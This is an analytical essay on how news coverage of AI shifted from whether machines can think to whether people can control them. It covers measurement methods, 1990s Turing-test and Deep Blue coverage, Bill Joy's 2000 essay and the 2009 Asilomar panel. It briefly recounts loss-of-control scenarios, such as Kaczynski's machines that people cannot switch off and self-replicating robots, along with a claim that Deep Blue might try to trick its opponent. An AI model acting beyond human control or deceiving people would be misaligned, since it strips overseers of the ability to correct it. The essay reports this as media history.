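# How mainstream public discussion of AI shifted from machine minds to machine risk

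## What counts as a shift in public discussion, and which archives can show it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build computer systems that do things for which people normally need intelligence, such as translating a letter or playing chess. Newspapers and broadcasters have covered it for decades. According to a common account, reporters in the 1990s liked to ask whether a computer could think, and by 2023 many were asking whether people could keep computers under control. This account is plausible and easy to illustrate with old clippings, but examples alone can't test it. Many thousands of AI stories appear each year, so anyone who looks for a 1995 story about the dangers of AI, or a 2025 story about whether machines can think, will probably find one. Testing the account requires deciding what to count, in which outlets, and by what rules.

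### Frames and agendas

A frame is the angle a story takes on a subject, including what it treats as the issue and what it treats as important about it. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) uses a borrowed definition of frames as "interpretive storylines that set a specific train of thought in motion". One event can be framed in many ways. A report on a new chatbot may be about its maker's share price, students who cheat with it, or whether it understands the words it produces.

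The account above involves three kinds of story, each illustrated here with an invented headline. The mind question is whether a machine can think, understand, feel or be conscious, as in "Can a Computer Ever Know What It Is Saying?" The control question is whether people can keep AI systems doing what they intend and stop them when they do not, as in "Scientists Ask Who Could Switch Off a Smarter Machine". Other harms are risks that do not depend on losing control, such as job loss, bias, surveillance and misinformation, as in "Hiring Software Turned Away Older Applicants". The hiring software may do a great deal of damage, but it belongs in this third category because its owner can still switch it off.

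Existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, overlaps with the control question but is not the same. For example, a program that keeps deleting files after its user tells it to stop raises the control question without posing an existential risk. A frame is also different from an opinion, since a story can take up the control question and conclude that there is nothing to fear. One story can use several frames, which is why Zai and colleagues told their coders to record every frame they found in an article. The mind question and the control question could therefore both become more common at the same time.

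Agenda-setting is the theory that heavy coverage of an issue makes the public and politicians treat it as important. In *Using News Abstracts to Represent News Agendas* (2005), Edy, Althaus and Phalen distinguish it from the older worry about media bias, because agenda-setting researchers have traditionally studied which topics become salient to the public, not which way opinion then moves. They also describe a "second-level" version, which compares the prominence of different aspects of a single issue. The claimed shift in AI coverage is of this second kind, since it concerns what AI stories are about, regardless of how many there are. Article counts cannot establish whether the coverage influenced readers or legislators.

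### Volume and share

Suppose a group of newspapers publishes 1,000 AI stories in one year, and 50 of them mention losing control of AI. Some years later, the same newspapers publish 10,000 AI stories in a year, and 500 mention it. Volume, the number of stories that mention a subject in a given period, has grown tenfold. Share, the percentage of AI stories that contain a given theme, is still 5%.

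Whether volume or share matters depends on the claim. Volume is a reasonable measure for explaining why a legislator started to worry, since she reacts to the stories she sees and not to percentages. Only share can show whether discussion of AI changed its subject. The two can move in opposite directions. If the mind question appears in 200 of the first 1,000 stories and in 1,000 of the later 10,000, its volume has risen fivefold while its share has halved, from 20% to 10%.

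The distinction matters because the amount of AI coverage has changed. AI was a latent issue in the news until the early 2010s, according to earlier work summarised by Zai and colleagues, and coverage has climbed steeply since. Mentions of nearly any AI theme will have risen over that period, so a chart of raw mentions of "loss of control" is almost worthless as evidence that the subject of discussion changed.

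A theme's share of coverage can also mislead, because it depends on which articles are counted in the total. Zai and colleagues searched eight newspapers in four countries for "artificial intelligence" between November 2020 and November 2022 and found 2,594 articles. They excluded about 1,000 that mentioned AI only in passing, for example in an event listing or a description of a company's products. If passing mentions become more common as the technology spreads, and are counted in the total, every theme's share will fall even if journalists haven't changed how they cover AI.

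### What newspaper archives hold

Newspapers offer the longest full-text record. Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen (2022, *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia*) chose *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* because, they write, these were the only outlets with every article from 1985 to 2020 digitised and openly available to researchers. Because of this availability, much of the long-run work uses these two elite American papers to represent "the media", although they show little of what tabloid readers saw.

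Raw search results also need a lot of cleaning. Cools and colleagues began with 43,732 hits for artificial intelligence and automation, and 10,089 were left after they removed very short items and duplicates. A chart of the original hits would have shown mostly items they discarded.

Zai and colleagues left "AI" and its German equivalent "KI" out of their search because they brought in too much noise, such as authors' initials, and they concede that they may have missed articles that never spell the term out. This hardly matters for a two-year study, but it could over thirty years. If reporters now write "AI" without explanation more often than they did in 1992, a search without the abbreviation misses a growing share of the coverage.

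### What television archives hold

The usual source for network television in the 1990s is the index of the Vanderbilt Television News Archive at Vanderbilt University. According to its *About the Archive*, the archive has recorded the evening newscasts of ABC, CBS and NBC since 1968, and its database holds an abstract of each story. It excludes local news and magazine programmes such as *60 Minutes* and *20/20*, according to the Center for Research Libraries' *Broadcast News Transcripts in Academic News Databases*. One would expect long features on thinking machines to appear in magazine programmes.

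Researchers using this index are searching summaries, and Edy and colleagues measured what the summaries leave out. They took 1,204 stories from ABC's evening news between August 1990 and February 1991, the months around the Gulf War, and had a coder look for nine topics, first in the transcripts and then in the Vanderbilt abstracts. The coder found 635 topic mentions in the transcripts and 318 in the abstracts, almost exactly half as many. The abstracts were much better at showing how common each topic was relative to the others. The ranking of the nine topics was nearly the same in both sources (a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match), and the rise and fall of stories about hostages correlated at 0.96. An earlier study by the same three researchers, *Using the Vanderbilt Television Abstracts to Track Broadcast News Content*, had similarly concluded that the abstracts can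 work in large aggregates but may be unreliable as a substitute for the news itself.

That is fairly good news for anyone tracking a big, established topic. It is worse news for the control question. Edy and colleagues warn that the abstracts probably cannot show a topic emerging, because a new topic tends to enter as a minor point in a story late in the programme. When a topic took up half of a lead story, they estimated a 68% chance that the abstract would mention it. For the closing story the figure was 37%. An item about a chess computer would plausibly have come near the end of a 1990s newscast, with any remark about losing control of such machines as an aside. So an index with no trace of the control question in 1993 is weak evidence that nobody raised it on air. The error also flatters the popular account, since it makes the 1990s look less worried than they may have been. (Asides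 about machine minds go missing too, but less often if the mind question was the reason for running the story.)

Full transcripts would fix much of this, and they exist for part of the decade. A 2013 survey by the Center for Research Libraries found that the subscription database LexisNexis held transcripts of ABC's *World News Tonight* from 1980, CBS programmes from 1990, CNN from 1992 and NBC from 1993.

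The Internet Archive, a digital library, is a much richer source for television news from June 2009 onward. It records broadcasts with their closed captions, the on-screen text for deaf viewers, which the public can search through the Television Explorer, a tool from the news-monitoring project GDELT. The tool divides each broadcast into 15-second clips and reports the percentage that contain the search words. Using a percentage guards against the volume problem, at least for the amount of monitored news. The tool's instructions list the remaining hazards: captions contain errors, the Archive has monitored more than 150 stations but not all of them throughout, and the search matches only exact words, so "russia" does not find "russian". Stanford HAI's *Scrutinizing Cable News* (2020) describes a similar tool for CNN, Fox News and MSNBC, which uses the same recordings but starts in January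 2010.

The convenient television record changes in 2009. Before then it consists of stories that an archivist summarised, and afterwards it consists of captions, which are used to count the seconds in which somebody spoke a word. If a trend is smooth in the first source and jumps when the second begins, the jump may reflect only the change in measurement. I would not expect the captions to help with the 1990s, but Vanderbilt's abstracts continue to the present, so a researcher could use them for the whole period and accept a thinner but more consistent record.

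### How researchers count, and how each method misleads

Content analysis means sorting texts into categories by fixed rules, by hand or by computer, and counting the results.

In hand coding, people read each article and apply a codebook. Zai and colleagues trained eleven coders twice, then had them code the same 110 articles to see whether they agreed. Their agreement on frames had a kappa of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance alone would produce. Results also depend on how coders' votes are combined. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) paid three online workers to label each paragraph. For one test theme, military uses of AI, they found that requiring two votes out of three removed every false label but also lost 41% of the true ones, so they accepted a single vote.

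However, coders can agree closely even when a category is badly defined. The most negative of the ten frames in Cools and colleagues, "Frankenstein monster", covers threats to humankind and the loss of human control, but their example is a machine that takes over jobs. The next most negative, "Kasparov syndrome", covers a possible future loss of control, again with job loss as the example. Even if coders applied both labels perfectly, the totals would still mix loss of control with other harms.

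Keyword counts take less work, and anyone can repeat them. A computer counts the stories that contain a word or phrase. The counts mislead when people start using new words for an old worry. A count of "existential risk" would miss a 1994 column about robots taking over the world, and would then show a surge once the newer phrase caught on.

A topic model needs no list of words in advance. The software groups words that tend to occur in the same articles, and researchers then read each cluster and name it. The names are human judgements, which is easy to forget when the results appear as a chart. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) gives the label "Existential Risk" to a cluster whose nearest words were "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out", but another researcher might have called it science fiction. A model with few topics can also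 miss a theme entirely. Cools and colleagues settled on ten topics for 35 years of coverage, including work, health, sport and art. None of the ten corresponds to the mind question or the control question, which are presumably spread across the clusters.

Sentiment scores rate how positive or negative a text is, usually from its words. They are the least useful tool for tracking this shift, because a story about layoffs and a story about a machine that nobody can switch off may get the same low score. The average score can also stay steady while the subject changes. Fast and Horvitz found coverage consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, even as the share of stories about losing control rose. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) cites an earlier study by Garvey and Maskal (2020), which found mostly positive AI news from 1956 to 2018, but that result is compatible with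 almost any mix of stories about machine minds, loss of control and jobs.

The scores are not reliable even for tone. Zai and colleagues ran a model that estimates topic and sentiment together on the newspapers their coders had read. The most common frame in both the hand coding (35.5%) and the model's results (29.6%) was progress, which presents AI as a practical help or a practical hazard. But the coders rated most of that material favourable to AI, while the model classified most of it as unfavourable. The researchers attributed the difference to the model's reliance on word combinations without their context.

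### What would prove the shift

Settling the matter would require a single data series that covers a fixed set of outlets from 1990 to today, with the mind question and the control question coded by the same rules and each reported as a share of AI stories. If the control question's share rose while the mind question's share fell, the popular account would be right. If the control question's share rose while the mind question's held steady, worry about control would have joined the older question without replacing it. If both shares stayed flat while the number of AI stories grew, people would have talked more about AI without changing the subject.

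A short search found no study of this kind, though one may exist, since the search did not cover research on news about machine consciousness. The closest is Fast and Horvitz's thirty-year study of the *New York Times*, which ends in 2016 and has a code for loss of control but none for whether machines think. The study by Cools and colleagues runs to 2020, but it has no frame for whether machines think and does not separate loss of control from job loss. Anthis and colleagues cover debates about AI minds and about slowing AI down, but only from 2018 to 2024.

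Other studies can't show the shift because of their dates alone. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) analysed five newspapers from 2009 to 2018, and *Tracing the evolution of AI* (2020) follows five outlets over thirty years but came out before ChatGPT. A Dutch project sampled newspaper articles at ten-year intervals from 1971 to 2021, according to IO+'s *Journalists are writing in a more nuanced way about AI*. Its design is closer to what is needed, but it counted metaphors.

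Researchers could probably build the missing series now. The newspaper text exists, and *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) uses a language model to do the coding and separates existential risk from categories such as over-reliance on AI. Its existential risk category covers extinction and the collapse of civilisation, so it is narrower than the control question, and a codebook of harms has no obvious place for an article that is only about whether a machine is conscious. A new codebook would need to cover both control and consciousness, and people would have to check the model's labels against articles from each decade, since a model that labels articles from 2024 accurately may be less accurate on those from 1991.

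For now, the evidence comes from studies that each cover part of the period and use their own codebook. A trend within one study is good evidence of a shift because the coding rules stayed fixed. Comparisons between studies are weaker evidence. If a 1990s sample contains little about control and a 2023 sample contains plenty, some of the difference may come from the change in coding rules.

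## 1990 to 2008: Whether a computer could think

Journalists who wrote about AI in the 1990s could draw on forty years of argument among philosophers and computer scientists over whether a computer could think. Two thought experiments from that debate were short enough to explain in a paragraph. From 1991, an annual contest also gave reporters an event to attend and a winner to interview.

### The test, the room and the contest

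The British mathematician Alan Turing published his test in 1950. A judge types questions to two hidden partners, a person and a computer, and tries to tell from the answers which is which. If the judge can't reliably tell, the computer passes. Turing predicted that by 2000 an average questioner would pick correctly no more than 70% of the time after five minutes, according to *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994). He meant the test to replace the question of whether machines think, which he considered too meaningless to discuss. Magazine writers mostly used it to answer that question. A columnist in Invention & Technology, one of the few to quote Turing's dismissal of the question, complained that nobody could bring up AI without mentioning Turing.

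The American philosopher John Searle supplied the best-known objection in his 1980 paper *Minds, brains, and programs*, and he retold it for general readers in the January 1990 issue of Scientific American. Suppose that Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in strings of symbols, and the rules tell him which symbols to pass back. With a good enough rule book, his replies would look like a native speaker's, yet he would understand nothing. A computer also just follows rules for manipulating symbols, so Searle concluded that running the right program could not be enough for understanding. He accepted that some machines can think, since he counted the brain as a machine, and he allowed that anything with the same causal powers could think too. The same issue of Scientific American carried an opposing article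 by the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland.

The Loebner Prize turned Turing's test into an annual contest. Hugh Loebner, a New York businessman, offered $100,000 for the first program to pass an unrestricted version and a smaller sum for the best entry each year. The Computer Museum, the host, announced the contest in *Turing Test Round One* (1991), which included an endorsement from Daniel Dennett, the Tufts University philosopher who headed the prize committee. He wrote that a computer that passed the unrestricted test would be "a thinking thing" in every theoretically interesting sense.

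The first contest took place in Boston on 8 November 1991. No program of the time could have handled open conversation, so the organisers let each contestant choose one topic and forbade the judges to use "trickery or guile". The organisers had recruited ten judges through a newspaper job advertisement. The judges held typed conversations with six programs and two people, instead of the planned four people, because some of the rented computers failed. Repairs took so long that the organisers cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven to meet press deadlines.

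Joseph Weintraub's program PC Therapist won the contest's $1,500 prize. Its topic was "whimsical conversation", so it could talk nonsense without going off topic. Five of the ten judges thought it was a person, and three judges thought a woman who knew a lot about Shakespeare was a computer. Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist who served as a referee, thought the programs were poor and the contest had no clear purpose.

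The publicity exaggerated the result. A reporter from Discover (1992), who found Weintraub in Manhattan between interviews, warned that anyone who had followed the news accounts might wrongly believe that computers were close to human intelligence. When the magazine congratulated PC Therapist on its win, the program repeated the congratulations word for word.

### Time's cover story of March 1996

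In February 1996 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, played six games in Philadelphia against IBM's computer Deep Blue. He won the match 4–2 but lost the first game, which no reigning champion had done against a computer under championship conditions. *The New York Times*, whose coverage of AI had reached a low in 1995, carried the news on page A32. An essayist in *Time* was indignant at the placement because he thought the event was "species-defining". He was scared that enough calculation seemed to turn into something better than calculation, and he added that people would one day be tempted to ask the machine whether it was conscious.

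A few weeks later, *Time* ran *Can Machines Think?* (Wright, 1996) as the cover story of its 25 March issue. Robert Wright used chess mainly to introduce the question. He started from a common objection, that Deep Blue wins by brute force and so isn't really thinking. He replied that other chess programs evaluate positions more as people do, and can easily beat an average player. Computers that recognise faces had also begun to process data in ways that resemble the brain. If machines were coming to resemble people in how they work as well as in what they do, the remaining doubt was whether they felt anything while doing it, so the rest of the article is about consciousness.

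Dennett, whose 1991 book *Consciousness Explained* had sold 100,000 copies, was the optimist. He held that the mind is simply the brain, and that researchers could therefore break the puzzle of consciousness into manageable problems. He expected each advance in AI to make it clearer that people are machines.

David Chalmers, a philosopher then at the University of California at Santa Cruz, drew the opposite conclusion from the same machines. His example was Cog, a robot that engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) were building with Dennett's help. Cog was to have synthetic skin. When the skin touched something harmful, it would send a signal to the processor, which would make the hand pull away. An engineer could explain the entire movement without mentioning pain. Signals also make a person pull away from a hot stove, but the person feels pain as well. Chalmers asked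 why pain exists, and what it is for, if the signals are enough to move the hand.

Colin McGinn of Rutgers University doubted that people would ever learn how the brain produces experience, and compared the attempt to slugs doing Freudian psychoanalysis. Dennett replied that if consciousness is the brain, it has whatever functions the brain has, and nothing is left over to explain. Wright admitted that he had trouble seeing what it could mean for a feeling to *be* a piece of brain, and reported that the two camps often failed to understand each other. Chalmers speculated that experience might accompany information that takes certain forms, in which case both Cog and a thermostat might be conscious.

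Risk hardly came up. Wright mentioned that computers were taking over people's jobs, but only to say that people were more deeply troubled by the suspicion that they too might be soulless machines. He reported that philosophers now took seriously the prospect of "a new species of sentient life". Neither he nor anyone he quoted asked whether people could control it.

Readers took up the same question. Of twelve replies in Time's *Letters, Apr. 22, 1996* (1996), eleven concerned whether a machine could think, feel or be conscious, and the twelfth pleaded with scientists to be more open to God. One reader proposed playing Bob Dylan to two identical machines. If one loved it and the other hated it, he wrote, real thinking was going on. Only two of the twelve mentioned serious harm, and neither asked how anyone would stop the machines. Alan Riches of Nova Scotia shuddered at the thought of "good-think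 and bad-think machines" going to war, and Harry Laudie of Quebec wrote that when computers lie and kill, they will be acting like humans.

The letters are weaker evidence than they look. Someone who writes in about a cover headed "Can Machines Think?" will discuss whether machines can think, and editors chose which letters to print. All twelve writers lived outside the United States, so the page probably comes from an international edition. It shows that readers were willing to argue about consciousness, but they may have had other worries about computers that don't appear there.

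On 5 April, less than two weeks after the *Time* cover date, *Times Higher Education* in Britain ran two opposing articles, both titled *Can machines ever be conscious?* The engineer Aleksander (1996) argued that they could, and the computer scientist Lanier (1996) accused his own profession of "collective self-flattery" for thinking so.

### Deep Blue wins

Kasparov lost the rematch in New York in May 1997 by two games to one, with three draws. This time the story was on front pages around the United States, according to *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007), an MIT master's thesis on the match and its reception. IBM's press officers had worked to get this coverage, and the company estimated that people saw or heard about Deep Blue more than three billion times, counting repeats.

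Much of the coverage presented the match as a contest between humanity and its replacement. *Newsweek* announced "The Brain's Last Stand" on its cover and asked readers whose side they were on. The Computer History Museum's *Garry Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* also says the coverage leaned heavily on the idea that Kasparov was defending humanity's honour. In the *Weekly Standard*, the columnist Charles Krauthammer titled his article "Be Afraid" and likened Deep Blue to an ape that has just made its first arrow. His article comes closer to the control question than most writing about the match, but he feared a rival that outgrows people, which is a different problem from a system that its own operators can't stop.

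William Saletan (1997) collected twenty reactions to the match for the online magazine *Slate* and ranked them by sophistication, with the crudest first. They fall into four groups:

| What the reaction is about | Saletan's numbers | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence: whether Deep Blue, or any computer, has it | 2–4, 9–14 | 9 |
| IBM's interests: who made the machine and who profited | 16–20 | 5 |
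| The conduct of the match: nerves, tactics, alleged cheating | 5–8 | 4 |
| Human displacement: machines overtaking people or taking their jobs | 1, 15 | 2 |

Two of these placements are debatable. Number 16, that the computer is only a pawn of the people who built it, is also a response to the fear of displacement. Number 19, that Kasparov has enough intelligence to demand new rules for a rematch, could belong in the first group. Either way, intelligence remains the largest group, with nine or ten of the twenty reactions.

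The question of machine minds was prominent in 1997, but it was not the only one discussed. Seven of the nine reactions are arguments over whether calculating, adapting or winning at chess amounts to intelligence. Only the other two, that computers have no emotions and that they have no self-consciousness, relate to what Chalmers and Dennett had been arguing about in *Time* a year earlier.

None of the twenty arguments on Saletan's list is directly about the control question. Number 16 has some bearing on it, since Saletan reassures readers there that people designed, programmed and corrected the machine. He does mention the killer robot of *The Terminator* and HAL, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but the robot appears in an argument about Deep Blue's composure and HAL in one about Deep Blue's need for technical support.

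The table counts arguments, but measuring each one's share of coverage would require counting stories. Saletan called "Computers are conquering us" the most common reaction as well as the crudest, and complained that many reporters "didn't even think" to ask whether computers can think. If he was right, a count of articles would make displacement far more prominent than its two places in the table suggest.

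Other witnesses remember the coverage differently. Hoekenga found that after the match reporters had besieged Searle and Hubert Dreyfus, another philosophical critic of AI, with questions. Drew McDermott (1997), a computer scientist at Yale who himself thought Deep Blue "a little bit intelligent", described a rush to assure the public that the machine was not intelligent. He did so in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the long version of an article that *The New York Times* ran on 14 May. Ten years later he told Hoekenga that he still found the rush a strange cultural phenomenon. Hartston (1997) had offered such reassurance the day before the final game. In *It doesn't matter if Kasparov loses swing in its step*, he told readers of Britain's *Independent* to ignore Deep Blue because people undervalue the really intelligent things they do.

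Both memories could be accurate if the question of whether a computer could think appeared mostly in commentary rather than in news reports. Reporters covering the match already had a story in the score, the sulking champion and the theme of man against machine. Columnists and invited experts needed something to add, and they could ask what the result meant. This is a guess based on a few dozen items, and confirming it would require a coded sample of the 1997 coverage.

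### What viewers and listeners heard

The surviving broadcast examples fit this division. Reuters' *Chess champion Garry Kasparov accepts third consecutive draw* (1997), which shows footage from 10 May, opens much like a sports report. Kasparov enters, greets the IBM operator and makes his first move, and then a grandmaster comments.

On 12 May, the day after the last game, The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer on American public television held a full discussion of the match late in the programme. The presenter, Margaret Warner, spoke to Dreyfus, Dennett and Frederic Friedel, Kasparov's technical adviser.

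Dreyfus thought Deep Blue's win had no bearing on whether computers would become intelligent as people are. He argued that chess is a closed system with fixed rules, so a fast enough machine can win by calculation, whereas everyday life has no such limits and people cope with it partly because their bodies and feelings tell them what matters. Dennett accused the sceptics of changing their standard for intelligence once a machine had met it. He said people credit a player with intuition when they don't know how the player does it, and would have credited Deep Blue with it too if nobody had known how it worked.

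Warner then asked Friedel whether Kasparov believed the computer was thinking. Friedel answered that it was behaving intelligently, not thinking, and that the behaviour was what counted for Kasparov. When she asked Dennett whether Deep Blue could have been trying to trick Kasparov, he said, "Certainly." Dreyfus disagreed and attributed it all to brute force. The claim that a machine can try to deceive a person might have led to a discussion of control, but everyone in the studio treated it as a point about intelligence, and nobody mentioned jobs or danger.

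Three days later Warren Olney devoted an edition of his Los Angeles radio programme to the match. Its summary, in *Deep Blue* (Olney, 1997), includes questions about whether the computer was really smarter, whether emotion had hurt Kasparov, and whether AI was "making us obsolete". The last question is about machines displacing people. Olney's guests included an IBM programmer, a chess master, several AI researchers and a Jesuit historian of technology.

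Both discussions aired on public stations, which could give professors more time than commercial newscasts could, so they probably make broadcasting in 1997 look more philosophical than it was. They also show that the philosophy came from only a few people. Dennett headed the Loebner committee, argued with Chalmers in *Time*, appeared on the *NewsHour* and helped with Cog, the robot that he and Chalmers both used as an example. Reporters who wanted to know what a clever machine meant often called a philosopher of mind, who usually talked about minds.

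### Bill Joy changes the question

The next big AI essay of the period, by Bill Joy, began with an argument between one such philosopher, Searle, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In autumn 1998 Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was sitting with Searle in a hotel bar after a conference when Kurzweil came over and resumed a debate he and Searle had been having on stage. Kurzweil said that people were going to become robots or merge with them. Searle said this couldn't happen, because robots couldn't be conscious.

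Joy took neither side. He had always thought of intelligent robots as science fiction, and was struck that a man with Kurzweil's record thought they were close. This led him to write *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), which the technology magazine *Wired* published in April 2000. Within a page, the essay moves from whether computers could think to whether people could control them.

The transition comes in a passage that Joy found in Kurzweil's forthcoming book. Kurzweil had taken it from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Kaczynski supposes that engineers build machines that do everything better than people. He predicts that people will hand over one decision after another because the machines make better ones, rather than that the machines will seize power. Eventually society will be too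 complicated for people to run, and they will be unable to switch the machines off because they will depend on them to stay alive. In the alternative, a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but admitted that he saw some merit in the reasoning.

AI was only part of Joy's argument, which grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a robot, an engineered germ or a microscopic machine might copy itself and spread. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities, but the new technologies might require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups. Joy expected that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, enough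 for intelligent robots. He expected a robot able to build improved copies of itself soon after that.

Joy also wrote about extinction in terms that would be familiar today. He cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity a better than even chance of "making it through". Joy thought defensive shields would be as dangerous as what they defended against. He saw one realistic option, which he called relinquishment. Governments and scientists would give up the most dangerous lines of research, as the United States had given up biological weapons. Inspectors would check compliance, and scientists would take an ethical oath and report violations.

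This does not fit the popular account well. More than twenty years before 2023, Joy, an executive at a major computer company, published a long warning about loss of control and human extinction in a well-known magazine. By October 2000 he was giving at least one talk a week on the subject, according to Dixon (2000) in *Manifest Technology*, and commentators had compared his essay to Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb.

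Other reactions were cooler. *Wired*'s own news site ran the headline "Valley to Bill Joy: 'Zzzzzzz'" in the first week of April. Joy had complained in the essay that people who knew about the dangers told him his worries were "old hat". He visited the computer designer Danny Hillis hoping to find him alarmed, but Hillis told him over dinner that change would come gradually and people would get used to it. Hillis had written much the same in *Newsweek* during the Deep Blue match, predicting that engineers would someday build conscious machines and that people would "get used to it".

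The most developed reply to Joy was Brown and Duguid's *Don't Count Society Out* (2001). They accepted that he had raised an important problem but accused him of tunnel vision. They argued that forecasters who look only at a technology expect it to advance unchecked, because they overlook the social forces that restrain it. In 1940, for example, the physicist R. M. Langer predicted that uranium would soon heat homes and power cars, without considering politics, cost or public protest. More recently, genetically modified food had seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s, but within a few years protesters, regulators and wary shoppers had thrown the industry into confusion.

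The food example only partly answers Joy. The restraints in that case worked because people became alarmed, and Joy was trying to alarm them. A boycott also does little to stop something that has already escaped and is copying itself. Brown and Duguid recognized this second problem and suggested that the physical environment, on which any replicating thing depends, would also limit its spread.

### Why routine coverage carried on

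Nobody seems to have measured the essay's effect on AI news, but the articles that followed suggest one reason it was small. Even sympathetic writers found the AI part the hardest to believe. Dixon, who took Joy seriously, wrote that his worry about robots seemed "more far-out, given today's feeble progress in machine intelligence". Brown and Duguid listed human-level AI among the inventions that always seem about to arrive. Joy had half conceded the point, writing that in all his years of designing software he had never felt he was building an intelligent machine.

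The essay also gave AI reporters little to write about. Its three technologies shared the danger of self-replication, but no AI product in 2000 replicated itself. Its most memorable image, a mass of runaway microscopic machines called "gray goo" that devours the biosphere, came from nanotechnology. Joy's deadline was also thirty years off, so reporters had no scheduled event to cover like Deep Blue's match against a famous opponent.

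Meanwhile, the AI that people could buy was modest. According to an American Heritage article on the history of the field, most people had come to see Deep Blue's win as proof only that chess reduces to calculation. The article gave reading machines for the blind and speech recognition as examples of what the name AI now covered. A reporter could reasonably see no reason to ask whether such products could be controlled.

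The press continued to run older kinds of AI stories, such as reports on Turing test contests. In October 2001 the *International Herald Tribune* covered that year's Loebner contest, at the Science Museum in London, under the headline *'Chatterbots' Fail to Fool the Judges* (de Aenlle, 2001). The article opened with a joke that you can spot the human because he gives up, swears and fetches a beer. A Salon feature on the contest, published nearly three years after Joy's warning, described the Turing test as how people would know that computers had caught up with them (Salon, 2003).

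## 2009 to 2021: Loss of control enters the news

In late July 2009, concern about losing control of machines reached the front page of The New York Times. *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* reported that leading computer scientists were debating whether to limit research that might lead to "loss of human control" over computer systems. The article opened with a robot that could find an electrical outlet and recharge itself, computer viruses that nobody could stop, and armed drones. The caption under a photograph of the robot read, "Servant now, master later?"

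### The panel at Asilomar

The scientists had met in February at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, had organised the meeting as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of moving genes between organisms. They had already halted some of their experiments, and their meeting led to safety guidelines.

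The article was calmer than its headline. The panel "generally discounted" the possibility of a centralised superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks. Its members also doubted that intelligence would arise by itself on the internet, and they thought anything like HAL was a long way off. They worried more about robots that kill without a human order, criminals who use synthetic speech to impersonate people, and the loss of jobs. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University arrived thinking Bill Joy and Ray Kurzweil were far off in their predictions. He left wanting to speak out more, particularly about how much data computers were collecting on people's lives. Most of these worries concern harms other than loss of control.

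The panel's own account, Horvitz and Selman's (2009) *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, was more sceptical still. It reported overall doubt about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about any large-scale loss of control. One subgroup wanted experts to tell the public that such outcomes were unlikely and to turn attention to nearer problems. The panel did see value in research on verifying what complex systems might do. Horvitz and Selman also played down the comparison with 1975. They had chosen Asilomar mainly because it was "a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", and they noted that AI researchers, unlike the biologists, tended to find their field's progress disappointing.

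The AAAI panel doubted that people would lose control of AI, but it gave reporters an occasion to write about that possibility. The panel was partly a response to earlier publicity. AAAI had cited anxieties in the media and among the public when it set out the panel's task, and Horvitz told *The New York Times* that "the rising voice of the technorati" would sooner or later have required some statement. Two days after the *Times* article, *New Scientist* published "Smart machines: What's the worst that could happen?", according to AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*.

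Some readers returned to the question of machine minds. In *The Singularity* (2009), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that the front-page article read "a bit like a bad science fiction story". A panel member, David McAllester, had told him that computers would definitely out-think people eventually, perhaps within a couple of decades. Fortnow disagreed because he believed people have a self-awareness no machine can have. Most of the 25 comments under his post are about whether the brain is a kind of computer. The closest any of them comes to the question of control is the item "Computers can be turned off" in a list of differences between brains and computers.

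### From the Turing test to "summoning the demon"

Researchers' views of the field's pace had changed by the mid-2010s. In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had felt that warnings from outside the field were alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently. Progress seemed to be accelerating, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work.

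In June 2014, though, the AI story that drew attention was about a Turing test. The University of Reading announced in *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) that a program called Eugene Goostman had become the first to pass. The program posed as a 13-year-old boy in five-minute typed conversations at the Royal Society in London, and a third of the thirty judges took it for a human. The university put the pass mark at 30%, which matches Turing's forecast for 2000, though he had not meant the forecast as a pass mark. Vladimir Veselov, one of the program's developers, explained that the boy's age made it reasonable for him not to know everything, a dodge similar to PC Therapist's "whimsical conversation" in 1991.

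Rebuttals appeared within days, among them *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), a post on a Harvard-hosted blog. The Christian Science Monitor headlined its report *Computer program passes Turing test* and added, "But does it really think?" Twenty-three years after the first Loebner contest, a chatbot competition could still prompt reporters to ask whether a machine was thinking. Kevin Warwick, the cybernetics professor who promoted the result for the organisers, also warned of a danger, calling it a "wake-up call to cybercrime" because a program that passes for human could impersonate somebody the victim trusts.

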